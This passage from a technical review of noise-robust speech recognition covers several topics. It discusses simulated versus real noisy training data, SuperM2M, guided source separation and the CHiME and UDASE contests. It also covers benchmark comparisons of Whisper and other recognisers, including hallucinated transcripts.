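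*TeleASR-Amharic* (Marilign, Molero and colleagues, 2026) describes such imitations, built for telephone support calls in Ethiopia. The harshest fixed version keeps only frequencies between 400 and 2,500 Hz, compresses and distorts the sound, adds hiss and mains hum, and silences the signal up to three times for 50 to 200 milliseconds. Under severe degradation, the best existing recogniser's WER rose from 23% to 79%. Training on more speech, altered in similar ways, removed 23.6% of the errors in extreme noise.

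This shows that phone processing can ruin recognition, but not that imitating it in training helps on real calls. Marilign and colleagues used the same family of alterations for training and testing, so the recogniser met familiar distortions in the test. They had listened to real calls and found many recognition errors, but could not publish the calls as a test set because they contained names and account details. For now, the case for imitating phone processing rests on a reasonable argument and a simulated test. Scoring the recogniser before and after the additional training, on a few hours of real calls recorded with the callers' consent, would show whether the training helps.

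Interruptions are even harder to imitate. In the Thai meetings, about 30% of the speech overlapped, and overlap raised the WER on every microphone, most of all on the distant ones. Overlap is therefore important to train for, but this result does not show how well artificial overlap prepares a recogniser. The most direct evidence comes from Attia and colleagues, who joined related sentences from adults and children into short exchanges for training, a fifth of them with a brief overlap. This lowered the WER on real lessons from 37.6% to 35.5%. They changed the choice of sentences and the overlap at the same time, so either could explain the improvement.

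Yang and colleagues obtained a far larger gain by adding a bystander's voice to the training speech for smart glasses, which cut the error rate from 27.3 to 7.4%. The test voices were audiobook readings played through a dummy head and loudspeakers. The researchers recorded the two voices separately and then mixed them, but they call the test set real because the glasses recorded it. Neither reader breaks off, speeds up or gets louder in response to the other, as people do when someone interrupts. The recogniser learned to ignore a second reader, but it has not been tested in a real conversation.

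## Training on real noisy recordings and on closer imitations of them

A recogniser can learn from any noisy recording that has a transcript. A front end that removes noise usually also needs the clean speech as a target for its output, but real recordings don't include it. The headset signal in CHiME-3 and CHiME-4 is a poor replacement because it is noisy and, as Wang (2024) found in *SuperM2M*, misaligned with the tablet's signals by up to 50 milliseconds.

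### Mixture-to-mixture training

Wang's solution sets the network a task that it can check without clean speech. The network's estimates of speech and noise must together account for what every microphone recorded. One training step on a real CHiME-4 sentence works as follows:

1. The network receives the tablet signals and produces two outputs, an estimate S of the speech and an estimate V of the noise, both as they would sound at microphone 5.
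2. For each of the other microphones, the software finds the filter h that brings S closest to that microphone's recording, and likewise a filter g for V. Least squares gives both filters directly.
3. The software adds the filtered speech and the filtered noise to reconstruct the recording.
4. It compares the reconstruction with the actual recording and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

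At each frequency, the reconstruction in frame t is

Ŷ(t) = h(−1)S(t + 1) + … + h(19)S(t − 19) + g(−1)V(t + 1) + … + g(19)V(t − 19).

Frames are 8 milliseconds apart, so the filters cover reflections that arrive up to about 150 milliseconds late. No filter is necessary at microphone 5, and Ŷ is S + V. For the headset, the software tries several time shifts for each sentence and keeps the one that fits best.

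If Y is the actual recording at microphone r, the error there is

L(r) = Σ ( |Re Y − Re Ŷ| + |Im Y − Im Ŷ| + | |Y| − |Ŷ| | ) / Σ |Y|,

where Re and Im are the real and imaginary parts and the sums run over all frames and frequencies. Dividing by Σ |Y| stops loud microphones from dominating. The total loss is

L = L(5) + the average of L(r) over the other tablet microphones + L(headset).

A small example shows why several microphones help. Suppose that in three frames the speech at microphone 5 is 2, 1 and 0, and the noise is 1, −2 and 1. The microphone records their sum: 3, −1 and 1. At a second microphone the voice is half as strong and the noise equally strong, so it records 2, −1.5 and 1. The correct split reproduces this exactly, with a filter of 0.5 for the speech and 1 for the noise. If the network put everything into the speech output, microphone 5 would still match perfectly. But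 the best filter for the second microphone would be 0.77, which gives about 2.3, −0.8 and 0.8, and the error there would rise from 0 to 0.57. (The real calculation also weights the frames, which the example leaves out.)

Some wrong answers also give a low loss. The loss depends only on the sum of the two outputs, so it stays the same if the network swaps them, whether at every frequency or only at some. When the noise has several sources, the network can also leave one of them in the speech output with little increase in the loss.

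SuperM2M therefore alternates between real and simulated recordings while training the same network. It uses the loss above on real recordings, and on simulated ones it compares each output with the known speech or noise, so the network learns which output is the speech.

### SuperM2M's results on CHiME-4

Wang trained on the CHiME-4 training set, which has about 2.9 hours of real speech and 15 hours of simulated speech. The table gives test WERs for one network design trained in different ways, with Whisper Large v2 as the recogniser throughout.

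| Training of the front end | Six microphones: real | Simulated | One microphone: real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No front end (one microphone) | 7.69 | 10.97 | 7.69 | 10.97 |
| Simulated speech only | 53.23 | 3.93 | 10.20 | 13.16 |
| Real speech only, mixture-to-mixture | 4.32 | 6.76 | 8.61 | 14.98 |
| SuperM2M without the headset | 4.46 | 3.93 | 7.02 | 11.80 |
| SuperM2M | 3.97 | 4.08 | 6.51 | 11.69 |

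With six microphones, the front end trained on simulated speech alone had a WER of 3.93% on simulated test speech and 53.23% on real test speech. Adding less than three hours of real recordings closed almost all of this 49-point gap. With one microphone, the same simulated training harmed recognition of real speech far less. The network therefore probably learned to rely on differences between microphones that exist only in the simulation, where the voice reaches all six at equal strength and without reflections.

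Choosing a front end by simulated test results would have been a mistake in both cases. With six microphones, the simulated results slightly favour the front end that fails on real speech. With one microphone, they favour using no front end, although SuperM2M removed 15% of the errors on real speech.

The third row overstates how well training on real speech alone works, because Wang scored both outputs and kept the better one. The fourth row is more useful in practice. SuperM2M performed nearly as well without the headset in the loss, so recordings from an ordinary device with several microphones may be enough.

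More simulated speech did not solve the problem. Wang compares SuperM2M with USES and USES2, two earlier front ends trained only on simulated mixtures. Training on about 230 more hours of simulated speech raised the six-microphone WER of USES on real speech from 78.1 to 85.9% and lowered that of USES2 from 12.1 to 10.3%. Both were still worse than the 6.69% for unprocessed speech from microphone 5.

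The 53% is a weak baseline, however, since no developer who had tested that front end on real speech would use it. The best earlier CHiME-4 system, a neural beamformer trained together with its recogniser, had a WER of 1.77% on real speech. SuperM2M, with the same type of recogniser but no joint training, had a WER of 1.61% using six microphones, close to the 1.49% for the headset recordings. With one microphone, adding a little of the original noisy recording to the output lowered the WER from 3.04% to 2.40%, so the front end must still have been removing or distorting some of the speech.

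All of this concerns one person reading to one tablet. The real training and test recordings come from the same device in the same four kinds of place. The filters also stay fixed for a whole sentence, which assumes the talker keeps still. Wang left conversations to future work.

### Adapting to unlabelled conversations

*The CHiME-7 UDASE task* (Leglaive, Borne and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in unsupervised domain adaptation for conversational speech enhancement (UDASE). Teams had to adapt a noise-removal system to the CHiME-5 dinner parties without any clean speech from those parties. They received 83 hours of recordings from microphones worn at the guests' ears, excluding the passages in which the wearer was talking. For training with known answers, they had LibriMix, a set of audiobook sentences with added noise.

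The organisers' baseline, RemixIT, makes its own training targets:

1. A "teacher" network learns from LibriMix to separate speech from noise.
2. The teacher splits the real dinner-party recordings into estimated speech and estimated noise.
3. The software shuffles the noise estimates and adds them to different speech estimates.
4. A "student" network learns to recover the teacher's estimates from these new mixtures, and the teacher gradually takes over the student's improvements.

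The targets contain the teacher's mistakes. Recordings without speech also produce mixtures with almost no speech to recover, so a second version of the baseline used only passages where a speech detector had found a voice.

The lack of clean originals also made success hard to measure. The organisers used DNSMOS, a neural network trained to predict listeners' ratings from the processed sound alone. They also built a simulated test set close to the dinner parties to measure the strength of the speech relative to everything else in the output (the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio, or SI-SDR). On this set, adaptation with the speech detector raised the SI-SDR from the teacher's 7.8 dB to 10.1 dB. But on the real recordings, the overall DNSMOS score fell from 2.88 to 2.84, which was also the score for unprocessed sound.

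*Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task* (Leglaive, Fraticelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the listening test that followed, in which 32 people rated short real recordings, both unprocessed and processed by each of four systems.

| System | DNSMOS, real recordings | SI-SDR, simulated recordings (dB) | Listeners' overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 2.84 | 6.6 | – |
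| N&B (Northwestern Polytechnical University and ByteDance) | 3.07 | 13.0 | Better than unprocessed |
| ISDS1 (Sogang University) | 2.90 | 12.4 | No clear difference |
| RemixIT with speech detector | 2.84 | 10.1 | Worse than unprocessed |
| CMGAN-FT (University of Sheffield) | 3.56 | 4.7 | Worst |

The system with the best DNSMOS score got the worst ratings from listeners. Its developers had trained it to raise that score, and the training apparently did so in ways that listeners disliked. DNSMOS ranked the other three systems in the same order as listeners did, but it predicted ratings of individual recordings poorly. Only its score for background noise agreed well with the listeners, with a correlation of 0.73, while the correlations for speech quality and overall quality were at most 0.50. DNSMOS gave pure white noise a speech quality of 2.86 out of 5.

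SI-SDR on simulated speech ranked all four systems in the same order as the listeners did. A random ordering would match theirs one time in 24, so the evidence is modest. But here, a carefully matched simulated test with a known reference signal was a better guide to the listeners' ranking than real recordings with an unreliable automatic score.

All four systems made the background less intrusive but made the speech itself sound worse. The contest did not measure WER. Recognisers and people tolerate different distortions, so even the N&B system might not improve recognition.

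### Guided source separation

Guided source separation avoids training on simulated mixtures by fitting a new model to each stretch of a recording. *An Investigation into the Effectiveness of Enhancement in ASR Training and Test* (2019) classes it as pure signal processing. A team from Paderborn University developed it for CHiME-5. Kanda, Boeddeker and colleagues explain the steps in *Guided Source Separation Meets a Strong ASR Backend* (2019).

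The method starts from a list of who speaks when. After reducing the echo, the software measures how the sound differs between microphones at each frequency and moment. These differences depend on where the sound comes from, and the method assumes that each talker has a characteristic pattern. The probability that a talker produced the sound is zero for anyone the list marks as silent and starts out equal for everyone speaking, for example one half each for two people. The software then alternates between estimating each talker's pattern and updating the probabilities according to how well the patterns fit the sound. The final probabilities serve as masks for an MVDR beamformer, which extracts the wanted voice.

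If two people talk at once throughout an utterance, the list cannot help the software tell them apart. The software therefore includes the 15 seconds of sound before and after the utterance, in which their turns usually differ. Because it has to wait for the later 15 seconds, the method in this form is unsuitable for live captions.

The method works much better with more microphones. Kanda and colleagues tested it on the CHiME-5 development set, where six devices with four microphones each had recorded the parties. Using a single recogniser, they got a WER of 58.1% with one device, 48.8% with three and 46.5% with all six. The previous approach from Kanda's team at Hitachi, which processed each device separately and combined the transcripts, had a WER of 57.5% with six.

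Guided source separation became the standard choice only after CHiME-5, where the two best entries used other front ends. The joint Hitachi and Paderborn system later reduced the WER on the test set to 41.6%, compared with 46.1% for the contest winner. *CHiME-6 Challenge* (Watanabe, Mandel and colleagues, 2020) made guided source separation the default front end for the track in which teams knew the speaking times. According to Cornell and colleagues, every team in CHiME-7 and CHiME-8 used it.

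The main reason is that a method without training data cannot suffer from a mismatch between training and use. The CHiME-7 and CHiME-8 rules allowed large amounts of simulated speech for training separators, but trained separators brought only marginal improvements. The team STCON added a neural network after guided source separation, which helped only after the team tuned the network together with the recogniser. STCON also tried replacing guided source separation with a trained separator, but it mixed up the speakers when turns were fast and the noise was loud.

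The rules also favoured guided source separation, because one system had to handle dinner parties, interviews and office meetings, recorded with different devices, without knowing where the microphones were. A company that builds its own device does not face this restriction, and a front end trained on real recordings from that device might do better. None of these contests tested this directly.

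The method's weak point is that it needs accurate speaking times. Watanabe and colleagues left it out of their baseline for the track where these times weren't given, because errors in estimated times might spoil the separation. *The JHU Multi-Microphone Multi-Speaker ASR System for the CHiME-6 Challenge* (2020) also lists accurate speaking times as a requirement. Human annotators had marked when each utterance began and ended, but not the short silences within it. When Kanda and colleagues marked those silences using a recogniser's output instead of a separate speech detector, the WER on the test set fell from 52.0% to 47.3%.

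Guided source separation does not remove the need for real training speech either. It often leaves other voices faintly audible, so all CHiME-7 and CHiME-8 teams trained their recognisers partly on its output. Kanda and colleagues tried applying a recogniser trained on 960 hours of audiobooks to the separated speech. Its WER on the development set was 62.1%, against 58.4% for the simple CHiME-5 baseline recogniser and 45.1% for their own, both trained on 40 hours of real dinner parties. The audiobooks differ from the parties in speaking style as well as sound, so noise accounts for only part of the difference in WER.

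### Measured rooms

Developers who cannot collect enough real speech can make their simulations more like the target setting. The most established way is to use room responses measured in real rooms. The UDASE organisers did this for their simulated test set, combining audiobook sentences with responses from nine rooms in three homes and with noise recorded at the dinner parties. Measuring each room had required seven to nine loudspeaker positions and two positions of an eight-microphone array.

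The set was realistic enough to rank the four systems correctly, but it does not show what measured responses add to training, because the rules allowed teams to train only with calculated ones. In the previous section's tests on live recordings, measured responses and noise improved results little more than half as much as real distant speech did, and measured responses had almost no advantage over calculated ones once the training included point-source noises. Measuring rooms is therefore more likely to be worth the effort for a front end with several microphones than for a single-microphone recogniser. Even then, a measured response describes sound from a loudspeaker in a fixed position, so it does not capture what changes when a person turns away or raises their voice.

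### Mixtures made from real meetings

Developers can cut utterances from a real meeting and overlay them instead of imitating a room. Li, Sang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The SonicAGI System for the REAL-TSE Challenge*, their entry to a contest on extracting one person's voice from a conversation, given a sample of that voice. They simulated half of their training mixtures from clean speech, calculated echo and recorded noise. For the other half, they overlaid the wanted voice and competing voices from the same meeting and added no artificial echo or noise, so every voice kept the sound of the real room and microphone.

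The tests used 4,930 real examples from meetings, homes, cafés and vehicles. The token error rate in the table is the word error rate (WER) for English and the character error rate for Chinese.

| Training mixtures | Token error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Fully simulated only | 70.3 |
| From real meetings only | 60.6 |
| Both | 59.0 |

Replacing the simulated mixtures with real-meeting ones removed 14% of the errors, and using both removed 16%. The gain might be smaller in unfamiliar settings, because about two fifths of the test examples came from collections of meetings and dinner parties that the contest used for development. Most of those collections also supplied training recordings, and Li and colleagues do not give separate results for the other test examples. An error rate of 59% is still far too high for a usable transcript.

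The method needs many hours of meetings labelled with who speaks when. Its main weakness is that the training targets, which are utterances cut from meetings, still contain background noise and traces of other voices, so the network learns to keep some of that noise. Li and colleagues therefore made a second, cleaned version of each target with an existing noise-removal system. In their larger system, training on the noisy targets alone gave an error rate of 54.1%, and training on the cleaned ones alone gave 59.8%. A loss that weighted the two 80 to 20 gave 53.8%, hardly better than the noisy targets alone, although it also improved the predicted sound quality. As in the CHiME-3 experiment on training targets, cleaner targets did not give better recognition.

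Overlaying utterances also adds the room's background noise once for each voice, so the mixture is noisier than the meeting was. Because the utterances come from different moments, the speakers don't react to being interrupted.

### Generators that learn the noise

A neural network can also learn the simulation itself. This generator turns clean speech into speech that sounds recorded in the target setting, and its training does not require matching pairs of clean and noisy speech. Instead, a second network learns to distinguish generated recordings from real ones, and the generator learns to make this harder. A front end can then train on the generated recordings, with the original clean speech as the target.

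The N&B team used a generator of this kind, called UNA-GAN, in the one UDASE system that listeners preferred to unprocessed sound. The team also changed the network design, trained with a second network that imitates automatic quality scores, and adjusted the contrast of the sound afterwards. Leglaive and colleagues do not separate the effects of these changes, so the generator's share of the improvement is unknown.

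Such generators are appealing because they might learn a new environment from a few minutes of sound. The UDASE result cannot confirm this, because the contest supplied 83 hours. A short sample may also miss some of the environment's sounds. For example, ten minutes recorded in a café may not include the coffee grinder. The generator may also alter the speech along with the noise, in which case the clean input is no longer the right target. Running a recogniser on generated speech with very little noise would reveal the worst cases of this.

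A developer could measure the gain from generated mixtures by training one front end on ordinary noise mixtures and a second on generated ones, using the same clean speech and the same few minutes of target sound for both. The noise in the ordinary mixtures would come from the pauses in those minutes. If the second front end did not give a lower WER than the first on separate live recordings from the same place, adding the recorded noise would be the better choice because it takes less work.

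## How to test large pretrained recognisers in noise

The CHiME-3 baseline was trained on fewer than 9,000 sentences. Large pretrained recognisers are first trained on a huge and varied collection of audio, and people often run them on their own recordings without further training. On CHiME-4's one-microphone test set, such recognisers make fewer errors on real speech than on simulated speech, whether or not their developers tuned them on CHiME data. They have more trouble with conversation, distant microphones and very loud noise, and some output sentences that nobody spoke.

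### Whisper and wav2vec 2.0

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). They wanted a recogniser that works in new settings without tuning. They trained the first version without data augmentation because they expected the variety of the recordings to make it robust.

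They compared the later Whisper Large v2 with wav2vec 2.0, a network from Meta that learns from untranscribed speech before it learns to transcribe. The wav2vec 2.0 version they used was trained to transcribe on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. The two had the same WER on clean LibriSpeech recordings.

| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 WER (%) | Whisper WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7 | 2.7 |
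| *Wall Street Journal* sentences | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 28.3 | 13.8 |
| AMI meetings, headset | 37.0 | 16.9 |
| AMI meetings, one distant microphone | 67.6 | 36.4 |
| CHiME-6 dinner parties | 65.8 | 25.5 |

Wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper scored the same on clean audiobooks but differed by 40 points at dinner parties. Noise accounts for only part of that difference, since wav2vec 2.0 also made twice as many errors as Whisper on newspaper sentences and telephone calls. The AMI meetings are a better measure of the effect of distance and noise. Moving from the headset to the distant microphone added 30.6 points to the WER of wav2vec 2.0 and 19.5 points to Whisper's. About two thirds of Whisper's lead on the distant recordings was already present on the headset recordings.

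Radford and colleagues also added noise to clean LibriSpeech recordings, using either white noise (a steady hiss) or the sound of a busy pub. They tested Whisper against 14 other recognisers, most of which had trained only or partly on LibriSpeech. At 40 dB many of these had a lower WER than Whisper, but in pub noise below 10 dB all of them did worse. The voices and words stayed the same, so the noise must have caused the change in ranking. The CHiME-6 test, by contrast, combines noise with distant microphones, overlapping voices and casual speech. It gives a better idea of how a recogniser will do at a party, but not of what causes its errors.

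Whisper improved less and less as its training data grew. A medium-sized model's average WER on 12 English test sets was 14.4% after training on about 13,600 hours, 10.9% after 54,500 hours and 9.9% after 681,000 hours. The last increase was more than twelvefold but removed only 9% of the errors, whereas the Baidu researchers had found that each tenfold increase removed 40% with smaller collections.

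### The gap on CHiME-4

Neither of these tests includes matched real and simulated recordings, so researchers have to go back to CHiME-4 to measure the gap between the two. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Efficient Learners of Noise-Robust Speech Recognition*, ran Whisper Large v2 on CHiME-4 without tuning it. Whisper produced five transcripts of each sentence, and a language model used them to write a corrected version. The researchers had tuned the language model on similar lists of transcripts from CHiME-4's real training speech. They also gave it a measure of how much the five transcripts disagreed, because disagreement tends to grow with noise.

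A model card from ESPnet, an open speech toolkit, gives scores for a medium-sized Whisper model tuned on CHiME-4 in 2023. Ashihara and colleagues trained recognisers on CHiME-4 with and without WavLM, the pretrained network they used when comparing simulated and real rankings.

| Recogniser | Tuned or trained on CHiME-4? | Development: real | Simulated | Test: real | Simulated | Test gap (points) |
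|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large v2 | No | 10.6 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 15.4 | −2.8 |
| Whisper Large v2 with corrections | Only the language model | 4.1 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 8.2 | −2.6 |
| Whisper medium | Yes | 2.5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 7.4 | −3.3 |
| No pretraining | Yes | 15.1 | 18.0 | 23.0 | 25.1 | −2.1 |
| WavLM, itself unchanged | Yes, the rest of the recogniser | 6.0 | 8.1 | 6.8 | 11.0 | −4.2 |
| WavLM, also tuned, with a language model | Yes | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.6 | −2.1 |

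The gap is negative in every row, on both sets, whereas the organisers' 2016 recognisers had a positive gap of 2.9 to 4.2 points on the same kind of test. Pretraining cannot fully explain the change, because the recogniser without it also did better on real speech. Tuning on CHiME-4 is not necessary for a negative gap either, because Whisper had one without it. The simulated speech could be too hard because of the mismatch in SNR at individual microphones, and the real speech could be easier because people articulate more clearly in noise, but no published experiment separates these causes.

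Pretraining helped more in real noise than in simulated noise. On the clean booth recordings used to make the simulated test set, the WER was 7.4% without WavLM and 1.5% with it. Without WavLM, the WER was 15.6 points higher in real noise than on these recordings, and 17.7 points higher in simulated noise. With WavLM, the increases were 5.3 and 9.5 points. WavLM thus removed about two thirds of the increase in real noise but less than half of it in simulated noise, so testing only on simulated noise would have underestimated its benefit.

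### The same recogniser with two different scores

Whisper Large v2 had a WER of 12.6% on real test speech in Hu's experiments but 7.69% in Wang's work on SuperM2M. On simulated speech, the figures were 15.4% and 10.97%. A likely reason is text normalisation, which removes differences in spelling and format before scoring. Whisper writes numbers, hyphens and abbreviations in the style of its internet transcripts, but CHiME-4's reference transcripts follow different conventions. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a transcript with "write-ups" had one more error than the same transcript with "write ups", which sounds identical. Radford and colleagues found that normalisation lowered the WER by up to half on some test sets. They also warn that their normaliser might favour Whisper over other recognisers, because they developed it by looking at Whisper's mistakes.

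The real and simulated halves of CHiME-4 contain the same sentences, so formatting errors should add about the same amount to each half's error rate. The gap between the halves is similar in the two experiments, at −2.8 and −3.3 points. The ratio of real to simulated errors is more sensitive to formatting errors, and changes from 0.82 to 0.70.

Formatting may also inflate the benefit of the language model. It removed 56% of Whisper's errors on CHiME-4's real test speech, but only 13% on *NOIZEUS* and 9% on audiobooks with added noise. On CHiME-4 it may have learned the newspaper's house style and financial vocabulary as well as how to correct errors caused by noise. Running the same correction on the booth recordings would show how much it improves transcripts of speech without noise.

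### Noise removal in front of a pretrained recogniser

A recogniser trained on a lot of noisy audio may do better without a separate noise-removal step. When Ashihara and colleagues put Conv-TasNet, a widely used noise-removal network, in front of their WavLM recogniser, the WER doubled from 6.8% to 13.7% on real test speech and rose from 11.0% to 17.2% on simulated speech.

*When De-noising Hurts* (2025), a study of medical speech recognition, found the same problem with a commercial system, Google's Gemini. The tests used speech with added Gaussian noise and a variant of WER that focuses on meaning. At one noise level, noise removal raised the error rate from 11 to 58%. With other kinds of noise, the harm was smaller but consistent. The paper suggests that modern recognisers have learned to handle ordinary noise, and that noise removal deletes useful details or leaves unfamiliar distortions.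 *Noisy Target Training Meets Drifting for Weakly-Supervised Speech Enhancement* (2026), which ran Whisper on CHiME-3's real recordings, similarly suggests that Whisper's training data included plenty of natural noise but few such distortions.

One remedy is to mix some of the original recording back in, as Wang did with SuperM2M. *Lightweight Front-end Enhancement for Robust ASR via Frame Resampling and Sub-Band Pruning* (2025) did this for untuned Whisper on CHiME-4, using the formula

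output = ω × noisy signal + (1 − ω) × processed signal,

with ω between 0 and 1. Suppose that the noisy signal is s + n, speech plus noise, and the processed signal is s + a, speech plus distortion. The output is then

s + ωn + (1 − ω)a.

The speech keeps its full strength, while the noise n and the distortion a both shrink. If n has a power of 1, a has a power of 0.5 and the two are uncorrelated, the unwanted power is ω² + 0.5(1 − ω)². It is smallest at ω = 1/3, where it is 0.33, less than in either signal alone. The best ω for recognition may be higher, because a recogniser trained on noisy speech tolerates noise better than distortion. The developer therefore has to choose ω by WER on separate recordings, preferably real ones.

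These results do not rule out noise removal, since SuperM2M lowered Whisper's WER on real CHiME-4 speech.

### Artificial distortions beside real recordings

Some newer benchmarks test many kinds of difficulty at once. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) alters clean speech in 114 ways, including everyday noise at 10 to 40 dB, echo and changes of speed. It also includes live conversations from CHiME-6 and AMI. Its robustness score divides the increase in WER over clean speech by an estimate of the loss in sound quality. The score is therefore not a percentage of words, and a lower score is better.

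| Recogniser | Clean WER (%) | Score, added everyday noise | Score, live conversation, distant microphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B (Nvidia) | 5.9 | 4.2 | 48.3 |
| Canary 1B (Nvidia) | 6.0 | 4.4 | 45.7 |
| Whisper Large v2 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 40.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 9.7 | 19.0 | 77.3 |

Whisper had the best average score of the English recognisers, even though several others had lower WERs on clean speech. For the nine recognisers in Shah's main comparison, the rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.95. Scores in added noise therefore predicted the ranking on live conversation very well, but mainly because the recognisers' scores differed so much. Parakeet and Canary have nearly the same score in added noise, and their order reverses on conversation, much as it did for similar CHiME-3 entries.

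*WildASR*, a benchmark from the company Boson AI, starts from recordings of real people and adds the distortions by computer. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, used it to test seven systems, including Whisper Large v3, GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 3 Pro. Before any distortion, the average WER in English was 4.1% on read speech and 19.9% on conversation. The distortions then raised it by different amounts:

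| Distortion | Increase on read speech (points) | Increase on conversation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated reverberation | 5.3 | 12.0 |
| Simulated distance of 4 to 16 metres | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| Landline telephone coding | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Clipped peaks, as from an overloaded microphone | 11.5 | 10.7 |
| Short stretches of noise between pieces of speech | 2.5 | 67.7 |

For the last row, Tay and colleagues inserted three or five stretches of steady noise into each recording without covering any words. Each stretch lasted 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, so a recording grew by two seconds at most. This was one of the mildest distortions for read sentences but by far the worst for conversation. Telephone coding showed the opposite pattern. Results on read speech can therefore be misleading about which problem to fix first.

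In the same benchmark, Whisper Large v3 had a WER of 21.7% on recordings of English-speaking children but 3.7% on computer-generated children's voices reading the same transcripts. The artificial voices had a child's pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady articulation of real children's speech. Background noise did not cause this 18-point gap. An unrealistic voice can distort a simulated test more than unrealistic noise does.

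Saini and colleagues provide the best recent measurements of how errors rise with noise in a room. The table gives averages for the 15 recognisers from their office comparison:

| Condition | Average WER (%) |
|---|---|
| Dry speech without noise | 4.4 |
| Simulated room, 14 dB or more | 10.1 |
| Simulated room, 8 to 12 dB | 20.5 |
| Simulated room, −2 to 6 dB | 41.3 |

A talker who moved through the room added another 1.3 to 2.7 points. The compressed versions of Whisper kept up with the other recognisers on dry speech but fell furthest behind in loud noise, so a developer who switches to a smaller model should repeat the noise test. The weaker recognisers' WERs also differed by up to 12.7 points between measured and simulated versions of the same office, far more than for the 15 recognisers in the table.

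### A reverberation test with doubtful scores

In *Whisper-RIR-Mega*, Goswami (2026) tested five sizes of Whisper on 1,600 LibriSpeech sentences with and without artificial echo. The echo raised the WER by 15.5 points for the smallest model and 2.3 points for Large v3, with the other three in between. Goswami concludes that echo affects larger models less.

The scores are suspicious, however. On clean speech, Large v3 has a WER of 29.0% in this test, while Radford and colleagues reported 2.7% for the previous version on the same collection. Its character error rate is only 3.07%. A wrong word normally contains at least one wrong character, and English words average five to six characters including the space, so a character error rate of 3% should mean a WER of at most about 17%. The mismatch is larger for the smallest model, which has a WER of 54.9% and a character error rate of 3.7%.

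A scoring fault is the most likely reason. It might cancel out when the clean score is subtracted from the echo score, but only if it adds the same number of errors to both. The character error rates do not support this, because they rank the models differently: the medium model lost least (0.48 points), followed by small (0.99) and Large v3 (1.44). Until someone rescores the transcripts, the test shows little more than that echo hurts every size of Whisper. A quick comparison of word and character error rates would catch this kind of problem in any test.

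### Text that nobody spoke

Older recognisers mostly misheard or missed words. Recognisers with a strong language model can also produce fluent text with no basis in the sound. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), Whisper writes a sentence even when a recording contains no speech, although Radford and colleagues trained it to output a special marker in that case. The problem affects many users, because people still download Whisper Large v3 about 4.6 million times a month.

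Loud noise makes recognisers more likely to repeat phrases or invent sentences. In Saini's test at −2 to 6 dB, the two smallest Whisper models had WERs of 117 and 137%, mostly because they made these errors in stretches without clear speech. *Index-ASR Technical Report* (2026) reports that heavy noise can also cause long, repetitive output in recognisers built on large language models, and that adding a large amount of real noisy speech to the training data reduced the problem.

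A transcript with an ordinary WER can also contain invented text. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) gives an example from *WildASR*'s noise-gap test. The speaker said "things about birds that still look like a dinosaur", and the recogniser wrote "other things about her that look like a". In the full 15-word sentence, the recogniser replaced two words, dropped four and inserted none. The WER is therefore 40%, but the transcript is about a woman instead of birds.

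Tay and colleagues therefore scored changes of meaning separately. On English utterances of fewer than six words, without added noise, the seven systems had hallucination rates of 20.5 to 38.5%. On recordings cut off mid-sentence, the rates were 6.1 to 12.4%. Short commands are common in voice assistants, and a plausible wrong command is more dangerous than an obviously garbled one.

### Language models that listen directly

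The system that scores best on clean speech may not be the best choice for a noisy room. Some newer systems pass sound straight to a large language model instead of transcribing it first. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared several of them with two-step systems, in which Whisper transcribes the speech and a language model works with the text. It measured accuracy on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. On that task, Gemini beat one of the two-step systems by 2.0 points on clean speech. With a babble of voices added at 0 dB, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, while the two-step system's fell by only 2.6 points, which left Gemini 5.6 points behind.

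The systems also differed in their language models and training, so this does not show that a separate recogniser is always safer. The noise was artificial too. *RSA-Bench* (2026), another test of such models, layers one to four noises over the speech to make its scenes more complex, but it still adds them by computer. Neither test measures how the models perform when people speak in the noise.

For systems that take written instructions, results can also vary with the wording of the prompt. Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten differently worded requests to transcribe the same recordings. The standard deviation across wordings was at most 0.6 points for English but 46.1 points for Chinese children's speech, which is larger than most effects of noise in this field.

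### Comparisons with listeners

Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with professional transcription services on 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings. The best service, which combined people with software, had a WER 1.15 points lower than Whisper's, and the purely human services were less than one point better than Whisper. On CHiME's real test speech, Whisper had a WER of 7.69% in Wang's experiments, while crowd workers had 11.84% in the *Deep Speech 2* preprint, though the microphones may have differed.

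Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff tested Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 against native British English listeners in 2024, using sentences that gave little context for guessing the next word. According to the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, Whisper Large v3 clearly beat the listeners in static noise, with or without a face mask on the talker, but only matched them in pub noise. A test with static noise alone would therefore have overstated Whisper's advantage in everyday places. When listeners missed something, they tended to write down fragments, whereas Whisper tended to complete the sentence with wrong information. Error rates alone don't show this difference, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a transcript.

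In *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025) used a measure from hearing clinics, the speech reception threshold, which is the SNR at which a listener gets half the words right. On unpredictable US English sentences without echo, the largest Whisper model performed like a person with mild hearing loss. Its threshold was 4.9 dB worse in German. In rooms with echo, it needed an SNR at least 5.9 dB higher than people with normal hearing did, or almost four times as much speech power relative to the noise. Hoffner and colleagues estimate from the difference between the languages that the model could outperform listeners in US English without echo.

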